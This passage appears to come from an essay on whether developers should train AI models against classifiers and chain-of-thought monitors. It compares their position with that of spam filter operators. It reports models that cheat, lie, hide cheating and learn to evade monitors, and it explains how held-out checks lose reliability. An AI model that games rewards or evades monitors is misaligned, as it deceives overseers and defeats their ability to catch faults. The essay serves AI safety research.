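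Only about 10 percentage points of the 58 came from the trained model making fewer false claims initially. Most of the rest came from correcting claims as the model wrote, which also kept later errors from building on earlier ones. The probes read a frozen copy of the model, so training could change the model's words but could not directly change how the copy represented them. Goodfire calls the result a first data point. It is encouraging, but false claims about history or medicine are mostly mistakes, which a model would gain little by hiding.

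Differences in what a model stands to gain probably explain much of the disagreement in the evidence. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* describes work by Kaufmann and colleagues that sorts rewards on the chain of thought into three groups: those that support the reward for the final answer, those unrelated to it, and those that conflict with it. Only the conflicting rewards made the chain of thought less useful for monitoring. OpenAI's experiment had such a conflict, because cheating was rewarded and admitting it was penalized. Cundy and Gleave built a similar conflict into their point system.

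The forum post concludes that developers should probably train on some classifiers, perhaps many, and save others for testing, in the hope that a varied set will be harder to evade. It cites an Anthropic experiment in which a model learned to evade either of two monitors but not both together. The post also favors gentler responses to a flag than a penalty. A developer can fix the task that made cheating possible, discard the flagged output, or work out which principle the model broke and teach it. This last approach is close to what worked in *Teaching Claude Why*.

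Steven Byrnes doubts that any such balance will last if systems keep learning after release. He argues that a system trained strongly against a fixed judge will eventually learn to fool it, while weak training won't stop the system from drifting from its original good behaviour.

The case for using an accurate classifier in training is fairly good for ordinary mistakes that nothing else in training rewards, as long as the developer keeps a different classifier out of training. But the evidence so far favours opponents of this approach when training rewards lying and cheating. A developer can't know that a classifier catches 90% of such behaviour, because nobody can measure the rate for behaviour they haven't thought to look for.

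### How a developer's position differs from a platform's

A developer has several advantages that email providers and social networks lack:

| | Email provider or social network | AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Who controls how the other side adapts | Spammers and authors | The developer, who designs the training |
| Held-out classifier | Possible, but authors can practise on similar ones | Possible, and the developer can keep it away from training |
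| What it can inspect | Messages, posts and accounts | Outputs, chain of thought, activations and training records |
| After finding evasion | Update the filter and wait for the next attempt | Go back to an earlier version and change the training |
| Who reports what the classifier missed | Recipients and readers | Often nobody |

Control over training is the most important of these. Cundy and Gleave could make a lying model honest by changing a single penalty. LinkedIn can change what it rewards, but it has no comparable setting to limit how far authors change their style in response.

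A developer can also remove the reason to evade. If a coding model cheats because weak software tests reward it, better tests remove that reward. Email providers had to rely on banks and card networks to make the pills advertised in spam less profitable.

But AI developers are worse off than spam filter operators in two ways. A spammer has to send test messages to get feedback from a filter, whereas a model trained with a classifier in its reward gets feedback on every output. Missed spam also annoys its recipients, who can report it, while a user who believes an AI system's lie may be satisfied and see nothing to report.

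A held-out classifier can also become a less reliable check without anyone training on it, if the developer selects against it by adjusting and retesting a model until it passes. Suppose the classifier catches a flawed model 80% of the time. If the adjustments never fix the flaw and each test is an independent chance to catch it, a flawed model will pass within five attempts 67% of the time.

Developers can limit this by recording how many versions failed before one passed, and by reserving a final test that they run only once. It is hard to keep a test fully separate, though. Kutasov and colleagues kept Anthropic's blackmail test out of their advice dataset, but they also used it to compare many training methods. The method that scored best therefore deserves slightly less credit for its score than if they had tried only one.
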